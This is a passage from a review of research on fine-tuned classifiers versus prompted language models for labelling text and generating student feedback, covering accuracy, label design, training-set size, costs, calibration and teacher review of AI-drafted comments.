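| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 93.6% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 90.7% | 91.2% | 82.8% |

Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points. The model wrote its verdict as text both before and after fine-tuning, so neither model size nor output format can explain the gain. When both models were fine-tuned, GPT-3.5 beat the far smaller BERT by only 3 to 5 points. The prompted models tested here are old, and a newer one would probably start higher and gain less from fine-tuning.

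Training also mattered more than size in a study of conflict events. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, tested nine models on 2,000 reports from the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types. The weakest of three fine-tuned models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, scored 72.9%. A prompted Llama of the same size scored 31.3%, and the best prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 65.9%. DeepSeek V3.2, which Meher estimates has 685 billion parameters, scored 56.5%. The highest score, 79.7%, came from ConfliBERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters pretrained on texts about conflict.

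Encoders also seem to have some advantage of their own. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained encoders and text-writing models by the same recipe. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a text-writing model with 1 billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the ALICE science questions, Llama likewise did better when it scored the rubric's levels than when it wrote the mark.

But choosing from a list does not replace training. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested "typed decision models", a new kind of model that gives a probability for each option in a question and needs no training on the task. They replaced the model in each of 24 published papers with one called Jev, using only a prompt. Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had been trained on the paper's own labelled data.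 The researchers chose many hard tasks on purpose, so these proportions don't apply to classification in general. They also read the option probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary generative model. Its scores were typically only 1.7 points below those of Clef, a decision model that Cloudflare built from it.

Most of the advantage therefore comes from training on the task. None of these studies tested the largest generative models released in late 2026, which might need less of that training.

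### What a label's name leaves out

Earlier studies reviewed in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) disagreed about which tasks need fine-tuning. Bucher and Martini (2024) found that small fine-tuned models beat larger ones such as ChatGPT on a task with few categories, but another study suggested that ChatGPT needed no fine-tuning when there were only about three categories. Thelwall and Yang suspect that some of these results were due to luck. The models are now out of date, and more recent studies suggest that the meaning of the labels matters at least as much as their number.

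In the conflict study, Gemini recognised bombings about as well as the fine-tuned encoders, with an F1 of 0.95, but its F1 on the label "Unknown" was 0.07, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for the encoders. Words such as "explosion" identify a bombing, but a model can't tell from the word "Unknown" which reports the database's coders considered too vague to classify.

Gemini's result on "Unknown" obscures how well it did on the other labels. Meher concludes that no prompted model matched any fine-tuned one, which is true of accuracy but not of macro-F1. Gemini's macro-F1 was 0.602, compared with 0.580 for Confli-mBERT, a general-purpose encoder that Meher had fine-tuned. Without "Unknown", the macro-F1 scores work out at about 0.67 for Gemini and 0.58 for Confli-mBERT.

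Šuppa and Kopčan found the same problem with less obvious labels. On 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev did worse than the original, they attributed the shortfall mainly to a rule that the annotators followed but the label's name did not state. A language model drafted these explanations and one of the researchers checked them, so the count of 18 is approximate. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. The label applied to 150 test posts, but Jev gave it to only 85. To test the explanation more directly, the researchers added such rules to Jev's questions, which raised its scores by an average of 2.5 points. A full search for better questions added 14.4 points, so unstated rules may be only part of the problem.

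Better labels made a larger difference in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, by Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026). They classified 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims as "belief", "fact-check" or "other". A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best prompted model, and 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompted models had to choose from generic labels such as "spreads misinformation". One of the claims was that a billionaire couple owned almost all the water in California. The annotators counted angry comments about billionaires as "belief", which few readers would guess from the generic label.

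With more specific labels, such as "outrage" and "endorse", Sonnet's average rose to 0.57, and it trailed RoBERTa by only 0.02 to 0.10 depending on the claim. The researchers drew these labels from the annotated comments, which gave the prompted models some help with the test. Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's earlier result partly to safety training that made it reluctant to accuse people of spreading misinformation. But Sonnet refused to label only 5 of the 900 comments, and the more specific labels closed about three quarters of its gap with RoBERTa, so the vagueness of the earlier labels seems to be the larger cause.

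Prompting compares better with fine-tuning when the labels are everyday ones. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned encoders with nine prompted models, including GPT-5, in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*. At judging whether a parliamentary speech was positive, negative or neutral, most of the prompted models equalled or beat an encoder trained on 13,000 examples. The encoders beat most of the prompted models at identifying genres and topics, which follow official schemes with 8 to 22 labels. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o ranked slightly above the encoders on average across all the tests. The encoders' lead on genre in the South Slavic languages may be inflated, because the researchers removed the more difficult texts from those tests.

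Encoders can also do well on everyday labels when they have enough training data. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found them competitive with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and often better, on four standard datasets, two of which were about sentiment. The training sets contained 25,000 to 560,000 examples, far more than a school could label.

For feedback, this suggests that prompting should work best for criteria that any knowledgeable reader would apply in the same way, such as "states that the blood carries less oxygen". Fine-tuning should help more with labels such as "evaluates evidence" or "partly correct", whose boundaries depend on a theory or on one group of markers. But Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description which labels would need training, so a teacher would have to test the prompt on answers that people had already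 marked.

### How many labelled examples are enough?

Fine-tuned models may need only a few examples to match prompted ones. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, found that they needed an average of 100 examples across eight tasks, but significantly more for tasks with only two labels. This matters for feedback because many rubrics consist of yes-or-no criteria. The average is also probably too low now, because prompted models have improved since the study.

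Šuppa and Kopčan give a more recent estimate for tasks on which prompting had fallen short. They gave several methods the same 500 training examples and measured how far each one closed the gap to the original paper's result:

gap closed = (new score − prompt-only score) / (original score − prompt-only score)

On one test of what a text implies, Jev scored 77.0 with a prompt and the original model scored 92.4. An encoder trained on 500 examples scored 85.9, so it closed 8.9 / 15.4, or about 58%, of the gap. These were the median results across 13 tasks:

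| Method | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% |
| Jev with optimised questions | 72% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | 97% |

An automatic search optimised the questions by having a language model repeatedly rewrite them, and a simple statistical model learned to predict the label from Jev's answers. Excluding one task on which the encoder's training was unstable, this method was about as accurate overall as fine-tuning an encoder. So with 500 labelled examples, a small encoder had no clear advantage over a carefully prompted model, but a large fine-tuned model did.

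Three of the 13 tasks were to score essays for content, organisation and language. Encoders trained on 500 essays reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.64 to 0.70, compared with 0.57 to 0.64 for Jev with optimised questions. With only a prompt, Jev's kappa on the essay collection was 0.21. Essay scores seem to depend heavily on how a particular group of markers uses the scale, which is hard to convey in a short prompt.

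The figure of 500 leaves out validation examples, the labelled texts that researchers hold back to choose between versions of a model. Jev's question search used another 376 to 1,000, for a total of 876 to 1,500 labels.

### Reusing answers to similar questions

Teachers who have marked answers to one question may need to mark fewer for the next. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by training BERT on the replication answers, then on some of the transcription answers. With about 107 transcription answers, it reached 90% accuracy, close to the 91.2% that a new BERT achieved with all 1,430. After further training on about 35 translation answers, it reached 82.6% on that question, almost equal to the 82.8% of a new BERT trained on the full set.

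The small number of new answers was still essential. Without any translation answers in its training data, BERT did poorly, although the paper gives two conflicting figures, 20.9% and 66.4%. BERT's input included only the students' answers, not the questions. It had learned to classify "no effect" as correct, which is right for replication and transcription but wrong for translation. Training on one question can therefore mislead a classifier on another question about the same topic if the correct answers differ.

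A teacher would also save less marking than these figures suggest. The researchers used another 429 labelled answers to each question to decide when to stop training. A teacher with only 35 marked answers would have to stop after a fixed number of rounds and hope the number was about right.

A fine-tuned encoder may have no advantage when there are no marked answers to a new question, as in ALICE's tests on unseen questions. A prompted model can work from the question and a rubric, so it is the more practical choice until a teacher has marked some answers.

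### Where classifiers go wrong

A classifier can be accurate overall and still miss many of the students who need help. The best BERT model for the translation question was 86.9% accurate, but error counts published by Agarwal and colleagues show that it recognised only 67 of the 134 incorrect answers. It marked 35 of the others correct and 32 incomplete. On the transcription question, the corresponding model recognised 290 of 302 incorrect answers.

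Students can be wrong in many different ways, so incorrect answers tend to vary more than correct ones. The researchers note that incorrect answers about translation contained an especially wide range of ideas, many of which may appear only once in a collection. BERT also had only 180 incorrect answers about translation to learn from, compared with 451 about transcription. A larger model did not solve the problem, since the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had almost the same average recall as BERT across the three labels on the translation question.

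This variety also limits how specific the feedback can be. A student who thinks the mutation changes nothing and one who thinks it stops the cell copying its DNA might both get the label "incorrect", but they need different messages. More specific labels would help, but each would have fewer training examples.

Even hundreds of examples can be too few. Meher's training data had 613 hijackings among 170,623 cases. Although each hijacking counted about 136 times as much as a bombing during training, Confli-mBERT's F1 for hijackings was only 0.37. ConfliBERT reached 0.70, so pretraining on the subject can partly make up for a shortage of labels. In the critical-thinking study, essays that evaluated evidence well were also too rare for a model to learn from. Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025), who sorted long political texts into 21 policy topics in *Beyond Token Limits*, report that overlapping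 labels also make classification harder.

Mistakes in the expert labels are harder to detect. The experts who marked the biology answers agreed with each other about 80% of the time. When another expert reviewed the cases where BERT disagreed with the original mark, about one mark in ten seemed to be wrong. But that review couldn't reveal cases where BERT had learned to repeat the markers' mistakes, because BERT agreed with the original mark in those cases.

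Agarwal and colleagues argue that automated marking is fairer because the software receives only the answer. That removes some sources of bias, such as the student's name. But an answer's grammar may reveal that English is not the student's first language. If human markers were harsher on such answers, a model trained on their marks could learn to be harsher too.

The biology study also can't show how well a classifier works for new groups of students, because the researchers divided the students at random. The conflict study was a harder test, because the researchers trained the models on attacks before 2017 and tested them on later ones. "Unknown" cases rose from about 4% of events to 11%, but the fine-tuned models still had the highest accuracy. Fine-tuned models can evidently keep their lead after some change in the data, though a new age group or a different curriculum might be a bigger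 change.

The evidence also doesn't cover nonsense answers. The researchers removed responses such as "IDK" from the biology data, but students will type them into a real system, and the classifier must still label them. A student who guesses "no effect" could also get full marks for replication without understanding it. A jumble of the right technical terms might too, if the training data contained no similar answers with low marks. Developers can instruct a prompted model to flag such answers, but they would need to test whether it does so reliably.

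### What each system costs

Labelling is probably the largest cost of a classifier, and published comparisons often leave it out. Meher estimates that fine-tuning Confli-mBERT cost $5 to $15 in computing, less than many projects would spend on a commercial model, but the terrorism database used for training already contained the labels. For a new science question, two people marking 1,000 answers each, at one minute per answer, would need more than 33 hours between them.

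The training itself is quick. An encoder in the study by Šuppa and Kopčan typically needed about 22 minutes on a graphics processor, and Qwen3.8-27B needed about an hour on a processor much more powerful than most schools own. Searching for better questions for Jev typically took 11 minutes and cost $1.66.

Encoders are cheaper and faster to run than prompted models, by a factor of 10 to 100 or more on both measures according to Valdes Gonzalez. In the South Slavic study, an encoder took 0.02 seconds per text, most prompted models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. This speed matters to a company with millions of texts, but it matters less for feedback because a student can wait a few seconds.

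The running cost is also small for a single school. Lee and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 comments twice each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about $3.11. At that rate, labelling ten short answers from each of 150 students once would cost less than $3. Longer answers, or a separate prompt for every criterion, would cost more.

When a teacher changes the rubric, a classifier may need new labels and retraining, while a prompted model needs only new instructions. But companies update and withdraw prompted models, so these can change even when the teacher changes nothing. They can also be inconsistent. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed. Some generative models also invent labels that aren't on the list. In the South Slavic study, a small DeepSeek model did this for 8% of news articles, though the rate was below 1% for four other models.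 Software can detect an invented label and retry the request, but it can't detect a wrong label that is on the list.

Prompting therefore reduces the marking but does not eliminate it, since someone has to check the system before students use it and again after each change. If a model is right on 85 of 100 marked answers, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.07

so its true accuracy is probably between 78% and 92%. A hundred answers are enough to expose a very poor prompt, but not to choose between two good ones.

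Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest reducing manual labelling by having a large model label the training data for a small one. The small model costs little to run, but it can learn the large model's mistakes. If the large model gives too much credit to partly correct answers, the small one will probably do the same. Expert labelling makes most sense for a question that hundreds of students will answer every year. If only one class will answer the question once, a teacher could mark every answer faster than they could label a training set.

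## How can feedback be controlled, and can the two systems be combined?

For a teacher, control over automated feedback has four parts:

- limits on what the software can tell a student
- a way to accept more errors of one kind in exchange for fewer of another
- repeatable results, so that the same answer gets the same feedback
- reasons that the teacher can trace

A classifier with expert-written messages does well on most of these. The teacher can read every message in advance, the developer can adjust the confidence threshold for using a label, and the same answer gets the same message until someone changes the model. A teacher can also see which label led to a message, but it is harder to trace why the encoder chose that label, because the choice depends on millions of numbers.

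A prompted model can adapt its message to each student, but its instructions only make unwanted statements less likely. Developers have therefore tried combining prompted models with fine-tuned classifiers, or having other models and people check the feedback.

### What expert-written messages leave out

*Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* directly compares prepared and generated wording. In autumn 2024, GPT-4o judged whether students' essays met each item of a rubric. When an essay missed an item, the software showed a message the instructors had written for that item next to a new one from GPT-4o. Five teaching assistants compared the messages over 20 one-hour sessions, using essays they had already marked.

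One item concerned negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as pollution from a factory. Students had to explain that these people bear the cost involuntarily. One student wrote that the cost fell on society, not on producers or consumers. The instructors' feedback was a suggestion to revisit the definition of an externality, while GPT-4o's was a question about how things would differ if the people affected had chosen to take part in the market. An assistant preferred GPT-4o's question because it pointed to the only part of the definition the student had missed.

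However, both messages depended on the same verdict, which was sometimes wrong. GPT-4o sometimes rejected essays that expressed the required idea in different words. When the rubric didn't define "demand" and "quantity demanded", the model also often misjudged whether students had confused the two.

Training a generative model on prepared messages does not give it the same limits. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate ITS Feedback on Open-Ended Math Questions?*, McNichols, Lee and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models on real student answers and template-based messages from an established tutoring program. The models learned the format of the messages but did not perform well on errors missing from the training data.

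Automatic checks can also restrict generated wording, but they mostly catch surface problems. *AICoFe Demo* (2026) describes a system in which three fine-tuned generative models each draft a comment and a teacher uses the drafts to write the final version. Software checks each draft for length, coherence and restricted terms, and requests a new one if it fails. A list of restricted terms can block a rude word, but it would not block "Nice work bringing in conduction!" even if the student never mentioned conduction.

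### Choosing which errors to accept

A classifier gives each label a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the student sees the message. Suppose a classifier looks for the label "treats cold as a substance" in several hundred answers to the spoon question. These invented figures show the effect of raising the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Answers flagged | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
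|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

With the higher cut-off, 35 fewer students receive a needless correction, but 65 students who needed a correction no longer get one. Precision improves, but recall falls from 89% to 53% if 180 students in total hold the misconception, so precision alone is a misleading measure of the change.

The best cut-off depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that a student has the misconception, M the harm of missing it, and N the harm of a needless message. Sending the message does less expected harm than staying silent when

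p × M > (1 − p) × N

which is the same as p > N / (M + N). If a missed misconception is three times as harmful as a needless message, the cut-off should be 1/4. A message that only asks students to explain their reasoning does little harm to those who were right, so it justifies a low cut-off. A message that tells them they are wrong needs a higher one. Few schools could put numbers on M and N, but even a rough ratio is better than leaving the cut-off at 0.5 because the software came that way.

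The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 contain the misconception, for example. Developers can check this on marked answers kept out of the training data. If only 70% of the answers that scored about 0.9 contain the misconception, developers can treat a score of 0.9 as a probability of 0.7. This correction may stop working with a new class of students, especially if the misconception is much more or less common among them.

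Bernado and colleagues argue that calibrated probabilities are hard to get from a prompted model, and that prompts don't reliably control the balance between precision and recall. In the coding exams discussed earlier, for example, one strict instruction led three models to give almost every student zero. But these limits don't apply to every generative model. Šuppa and Kopčan read the probability of each option directly from Qwen3.8-27B, and a developer with access to such probabilities could calibrate them and set a cut-off.

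### Fixing the verdict before the wording

The most obvious way to combine the two systems is to diagnose the student's error first, then have a generative model write the feedback. *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* describes a version of this in a physics course at Purdue University with more than 1,000 students. One quiz question asks what force a block exerts on the block beneath it as the two move together. Each wrong option matches an error in direction, mass, or both. Students first explain their strategy in at least 50 words, without numbers, symbols or formulae. A generative model predicts the two most likely errors, in order, then writes advice modelled on 50 comments by teaching experts.

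In each of the three previous semesters, more than half of the students got this question wrong. In spring 2026, with the feedback, fewer than 10% did. Yet the best method of predicting the error type was only 61% accurate in the researchers' tests. The researchers credit the improvement to the experts' comments, which drew attention to commonly missed ideas regardless of which error was predicted.

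A simpler explanation is that two of the three wrong options have the force in the wrong direction, so a reminder to think about direction helps students rule them out. The students also had the advice in front of them when they answered, and each semester had a different class. The feedback probably helped them answer this question, but the comparison doesn't show whether they could solve a new problem later without it.

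A correct verdict does not guarantee correct wording. In the Munich statistics exam, GPT-4 received the right answers, but about 7% of its messages still contained an error. An incorrect verdict may do more harm in this design than in one with stock messages, because the generative model will explain the supposed mistake by referring to the student's own sentences, which could make the verdict more convincing.

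A more cautious version uses conventional software to judge and correct answers, and offers a generated explanation as an option. Thomas and colleagues did this in their tutor-training lessons. Every trainee received corrective feedback that involved no language model, so any benefit from the explanations was in addition to the benefit of ordinary feedback. The explanations did not significantly lengthen the lessons.

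### Breaking a judgement into smaller ones

EduBehaviors, the framework by Bernado and colleagues, makes the reasons for a verdict easier to trace. It begins with a list of assertions, which are simple statements about a sentence that are either true or false, such as "utterance asks a question". For the spoon answer, they might include "says which object is warmer" and "describes cold as moving". A language model marks each assertion as true or false. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combines the marks:

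probability of a label = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …))

Each A is 1 if the assertion is true and 0 if it is false. The regression learns the starting value b and the weights w from expert-labelled examples. Suppose that for "pressing for reasoning" b is −3, "asks a question" has a weight of 1, and "asks why or how" has a weight of 3.5. A sentence that does both has a total of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. If it only asks a question, the total is −2 and the probability is 12%, and a reader can see from the weights that the difference comes from "asks why or how".

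Bernado and colleagues tested the framework on the teachers' talk moves in TalkMoves, the collection of mathematics lessons. They used 203 assertions, of which 100 simply recorded whether a sentence contained a particular common word. These are some of the results:

| What marked the assertions | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.764 | 0.756 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.750 | 0.731 |
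| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.649 | 0.648 |
| Small encoders | 0.590 | 0.636 |
| No model, common words only | 0.388 | 0.366 |

The top score matches the fine-tuned RoBERTa's 0.76 and is well above the prompted Claude Opus 4.5's 0.61. When the easy label "none" is excluded, Claude Opus 5's F1 averages 0.73, somewhat below the roughly 0.79 of Suresh and colleagues' RoBERTa models.

The comparison with prompting isn't quite fair. Claude Opus 5 is a newer model, and the regression learned from experts' labels, whereas the prompted model was given only a few of them as examples. The labels seem to explain much of the difference. On "pressing for reasoning", the regression that used only common words had an F1 of 0.66, while the prompted Claude, which also had a manual, had an F1 of about 0.39, calculated from its precision and recall.

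The framework's main advantage is that it helps researchers locate mistakes. Claude Opus 5's version made 1,654 errors. In 45% of them, another model's true-or-false marks would have led to the right label, so at least one of Claude's marks was probably wrong. In the other 55%, no other model's marks would have done so, which suggests that the list of assertions or the rule for combining them was inadequate. A researcher can reword one assertion and leave the others alone, or change the rule without running the language model again.

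The tracing stops at the assertions, because nobody can see why a language model marked one as true. The five language models often disagreed about whether an assertion was true, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52. Small encoders trained on the language models' marks always give the same output for the same input and can run on a laptop, but they did badly on "revoicing", where a teacher rephrases a student's words, with an F1 of 0.22. Revoicing is hard to detect without knowing what the student said, and the encoders saw each sentence without the ones before it. Nobody has yet shown that the framework works as well on students' writing, or that feedback based on it helps anyone.

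### Passing on doubtful cases

A system can use a second model only when the first has low confidence, instead of combining both on every answer. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted survey comments from the retailer Walmart into 16 topics. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 21,000 comments had an F1 of 96%, and GPT-3.5 had 83% at best. When RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5, the system passed the comment to GPT-3.5. The combined F1 was 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 on everything.

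GPT-3.5 can improve on RoBERTa's results despite being the weaker model, because it only has to do better on the comments RoBERTa passes on. If RoBERTa's confidence is well calibrated, it is wrong on more than half of those. The saving does not account for the cost of the labels, which Mathur and colleagues estimate at about $11,000 in human work. GPT-3.5 is also obsolete, and the topics had clear definitions that did not overlap, unlike many qualities in student work. With a current generative model, the combination might help more, or the classifier might no longer be worth training.

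A school could instead have a teacher check the answers that the classifier labels with low confidence. Suppose the classifier labels 850 of 1,000 answers correctly. A teacher reads only the 200 with the lowest confidence and corrects 90 of the 150 mistakes, which raises accuracy from 85% to 94%. The other 60 students still get the wrong feedback, and the teacher has no reason to check it because the classifier was confident about their answers.

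### Asking the same model again

Another way to detect uncertainty in a generative model's answers is to ask it the same question several times. The Hechinger Report described a 2024 study in which Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley, had ChatGPT solve each mathematics problem ten times and kept the most common answer. The error rate fell from 25% to zero in basic algebra, from 47% to 2% in intermediate algebra, and from 27% to 2% in college algebra. In statistics it fell only from 29% to 13%.

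Repetition removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it can reinforce those that don't. If a model has probability p of judging a yes-or-no criterion correctly, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least two of three attempts are correct is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each run independently has a 70% chance of being correct, a majority vote over three runs raises that to 78%, but if the chance is 40%, voting lowers it to 35%. Voting therefore won't correct a model that usually gives too much credit to partly correct answers. In the Israeli biology study, for example, GPT-5.2 often misjudged such answers even after a majority vote over three runs.

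The method is also easier to use on verdicts than on feedback. Software can count how often a model answers "met", but two useful comments on the same essay may share no sentences. A practical design would repeat the judgement, hold the answer for a teacher if the verdicts differed, and generate the feedback only once.

Pardos and Bhandari also tested ChatGPT's solutions on learners. Adults who could see them as hints improved by 17% on a short test, compared with less than 12% for those who could see hints written by human tutors. Those without hints hardly improved. However, the researchers had first removed ChatGPT's wrong answers, so the experiment tested reliable hints rather than the voting method. About 120 of the roughly 400 participants dropped out.

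### Having a second model check the feedback

A reviewing model can check generated feedback before the student sees it, then approve it, reject it or choose the best of several drafts. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested such a reviewer, also called the "Dean of LLM Tutors". Three people labelled 200 pieces of feedback on computer science assignments for 16 features. Six concerned content (such as whether the feedback was specific), seven concerned Hattie and Timperley's questions and levels, and three were types of hallucination. To protect students' privacy, a language model had written the student submissions by imitating real ones.

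The researchers prompted several models to act as reviewers and also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 of the labelled examples. These are the kappas for the fine-tuned reviewer, the prompted model that was best at detecting hallucinations, and the people:

| Reviewer | All features | Content | Questions and levels | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.315 | 0.457 | 0.362 |
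| o3-pro, few-shot | 0.605 | −0.019 | 0.489 | 0.430 |
| Human coders, average | 0.655 | 0.485 | 0.464 | 0.704 |

The fine-tuned reviewer was much less reliable than people on hallucinations, the errors that a reviewer most needs to catch. It appears to match the human coders overall, but its overall kappa of 0.686 is far above its results for any of the three groups. As in the critical-thinking study, pooling features with different typical labels probably raises the figure.

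Even o3-pro's 0.430 may be too high, because the human coders could look at labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro when they judged hallucinations. If these influenced the coders, the standard they set was already biased towards o3-pro. The human figures are also uncertain because they come from only 16 pieces of feedback.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 feedback messages contain a false statement, and the reviewer stops 60 of them along with 90 sound ones. Forty false messages still reach students, and the 150 replacements also need checking. That may be acceptable for low-stakes practice, but the teacher should not treat the reviewer's approval as proof that a message is accurate.

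Qian and colleagues also used the fine-tuned reviewer to compare models that write feedback. It flagged hallucinations in 19.5% of the comments from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, but in only 1% of those from GPT-4.1 and 0.5% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap is large enough to suggest that the small model hallucinated more, but the exact rates are doubtful because the reviewer misses some hallucinations and was itself a version of GPT-4.1.

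Reviewer models can also select feedback for quality. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained separate models to rate essay feedback for specificity, helpfulness and validity, and used them to choose among drafts. The ratings closely matched experts' ratings, and the chosen feedback led to better revisions. But small language models made the revisions, and a model may act on advice that a 13-year-old would misunderstand or ignore, so the better revisions are weak evidence that the feedback would help students.

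### Leaving the final decision to teachers

Teachers can catch errors that software misses, if they look for them. For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators between November 2023 and February 2024. The educators felt better equipped to handle technical problems such as hallucinations than wider effects on learning or workload.

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined what teachers did with AI-drafted feedback. On Tutoria, a platform that works with Moodle and Google Classroom, teachers mark a short answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A generative model (GPT-4 in early versions, DeepSeek-V3 later) receives that verdict and drafts a comment, which the teacher can send, edit or rewrite. The data covered 1,349 drafts and 117 teachers.

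Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. Fifty-seven teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth changed at least about two thirds of their drafts. The high share of unchanged drafts could mean that most were good, especially since the teachers had already supplied the verdicts, or that busy teachers sent them without much review. The researchers did not check whether the drafts were accurate, and they warn that accepting a draft isn't the same as agreeing with it.

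When teachers did edit the drafts, they mainly shortened them. The average length fell from 48 words to 41, and the share that went beyond a simple correction to give explanations or strategies fell from 60% to 48%. Some edits reversed the judgement, as when a teacher replaced congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Others may have removed something useful. Borchers and colleagues note that a shorter comment is easier to take in but may lack the explanation a student needs.

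They also tried to predict which drafts teachers would edit, so that a system could flag them. Given one edited and one unedited draft, the best model ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, but the plausible range extended down to 54%, barely better than chance. Even an accurate model would identify drafts that teachers tend to dislike, which might not be the ones with errors.

A more promising approach is to highlight the sentences behind each of GPT-4o's verdicts, which the teaching assistants in the economics study said made its mistakes easy to spot and correct. Almost all of them also said they would read the essay and form their own view before looking at the software's. That would guard against errors but save less time. However, they had already marked these essays before they saw the feedback, so they were better placed to notice mistakes than a teacher reading an essay for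 the first time.

### Which combinations have researchers tested on learning?

The evidence for EduBehaviors and DeanLLM covers only agreement with human labels, and the routing system was tested on survey comments. The Tutoria data on teacher revision show what teachers changed but not what students learned. However, Borchers and colleagues cite a study of second-language writing by Khojasteh and colleagues, in which students who received feedback from both a teacher and an AI system improved more in coherence and grammar than those who received only one kind.

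Designs that give the model the diagnosis or the correct answer have more support, mainly from the UK trial of LearnLM and the Socratic tutor in the fencing experiment. Neither experiment compared a supplied diagnosis with one the model made itself, so they show that the design can work but not how much the supplied information contributed.

*Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan) describes other randomised trials, which test AI-generated help more generally by comparing explanations and feedback with no support in middle-school mathematics. According to a review in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026), a 2026 trial by Worden and colleagues found that generated feedback improved short-term learning among students who knew less.

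Demszky and colleagues ran one of the largest trials of a system that combines fine-tuned classifiers with a generative model. The system gave tutors feedback on their teaching, rather than giving students feedback on their work. They published the trial in November 2026, but the sessions took place in spring 2024 on Schoolhouse.world, a free tutoring platform. Its volunteer tutors, mostly high-school students, prepare small groups for the mathematics part of the SAT, a US university admissions test. The trial covered 1,030 tutors, 7,443 learners and 6,508 recorded sessions in two four-week courses.

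A random third of the tutors received no feedback. For the rest, classifiers searched the transcripts for moments when the tutor invited or built on learners' ideas, and GPT-4 Turbo filtered out doubtful examples. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote suggestions for the next session, using a prompt that listed the platform's own teaching strategies. Tutors saw these next to statistics such as their share of the talking. These were the main results:

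| Outcome | Without feedback | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor invites learners' ideas, per hour | 17.2 | +1.4 (8%) |
| Tutor builds on learners' ideas, per hour | 5.9 | +0.5 (9%) |
| Learners explain their reasoning, per hour | 1.6 | +0.24 (15%) |
| Tutor's share of speaking time | 91.5% | No significant change |
| Practice-test score | 66% | No significant change |

Attendance and learners' satisfaction did not improve significantly either. The 15% rise amounts to only about one extra explanation every four hours. For half of the tutors who received feedback, learners also saw how much their group had talked, but this made no further difference to the discussions. Tutors can choose to ask better questions, but they can't make learners answer, and in interviews 10 of 17 tutors said that getting learners to engage was their biggest challenge.

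The feedback may have affected learning even though practice test scores didn't improve. The tests varied in difficulty, the courses were short, and a technical fault kept much of the feedback from tutors in the second course. The trial also had no scores from the SAT itself. But it gives no reason to assume that better discussion will quickly lead to better marks.

The study also can't show whether the classifiers and GPT-4 Turbo worked better together than either would have alone, because every tutor who received feedback got both. The interviews provide a hint, since 13 of the 17 tutors never acted on the highlighted moments from their transcripts, while 11 remembered acting on GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions. Three of those 11 had made the same change, replacing "any questions?" with "what questions do you have?" or something similar. The prompt already contained that advice, so GPT-4 Turbo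 was passing on a message written by experts.
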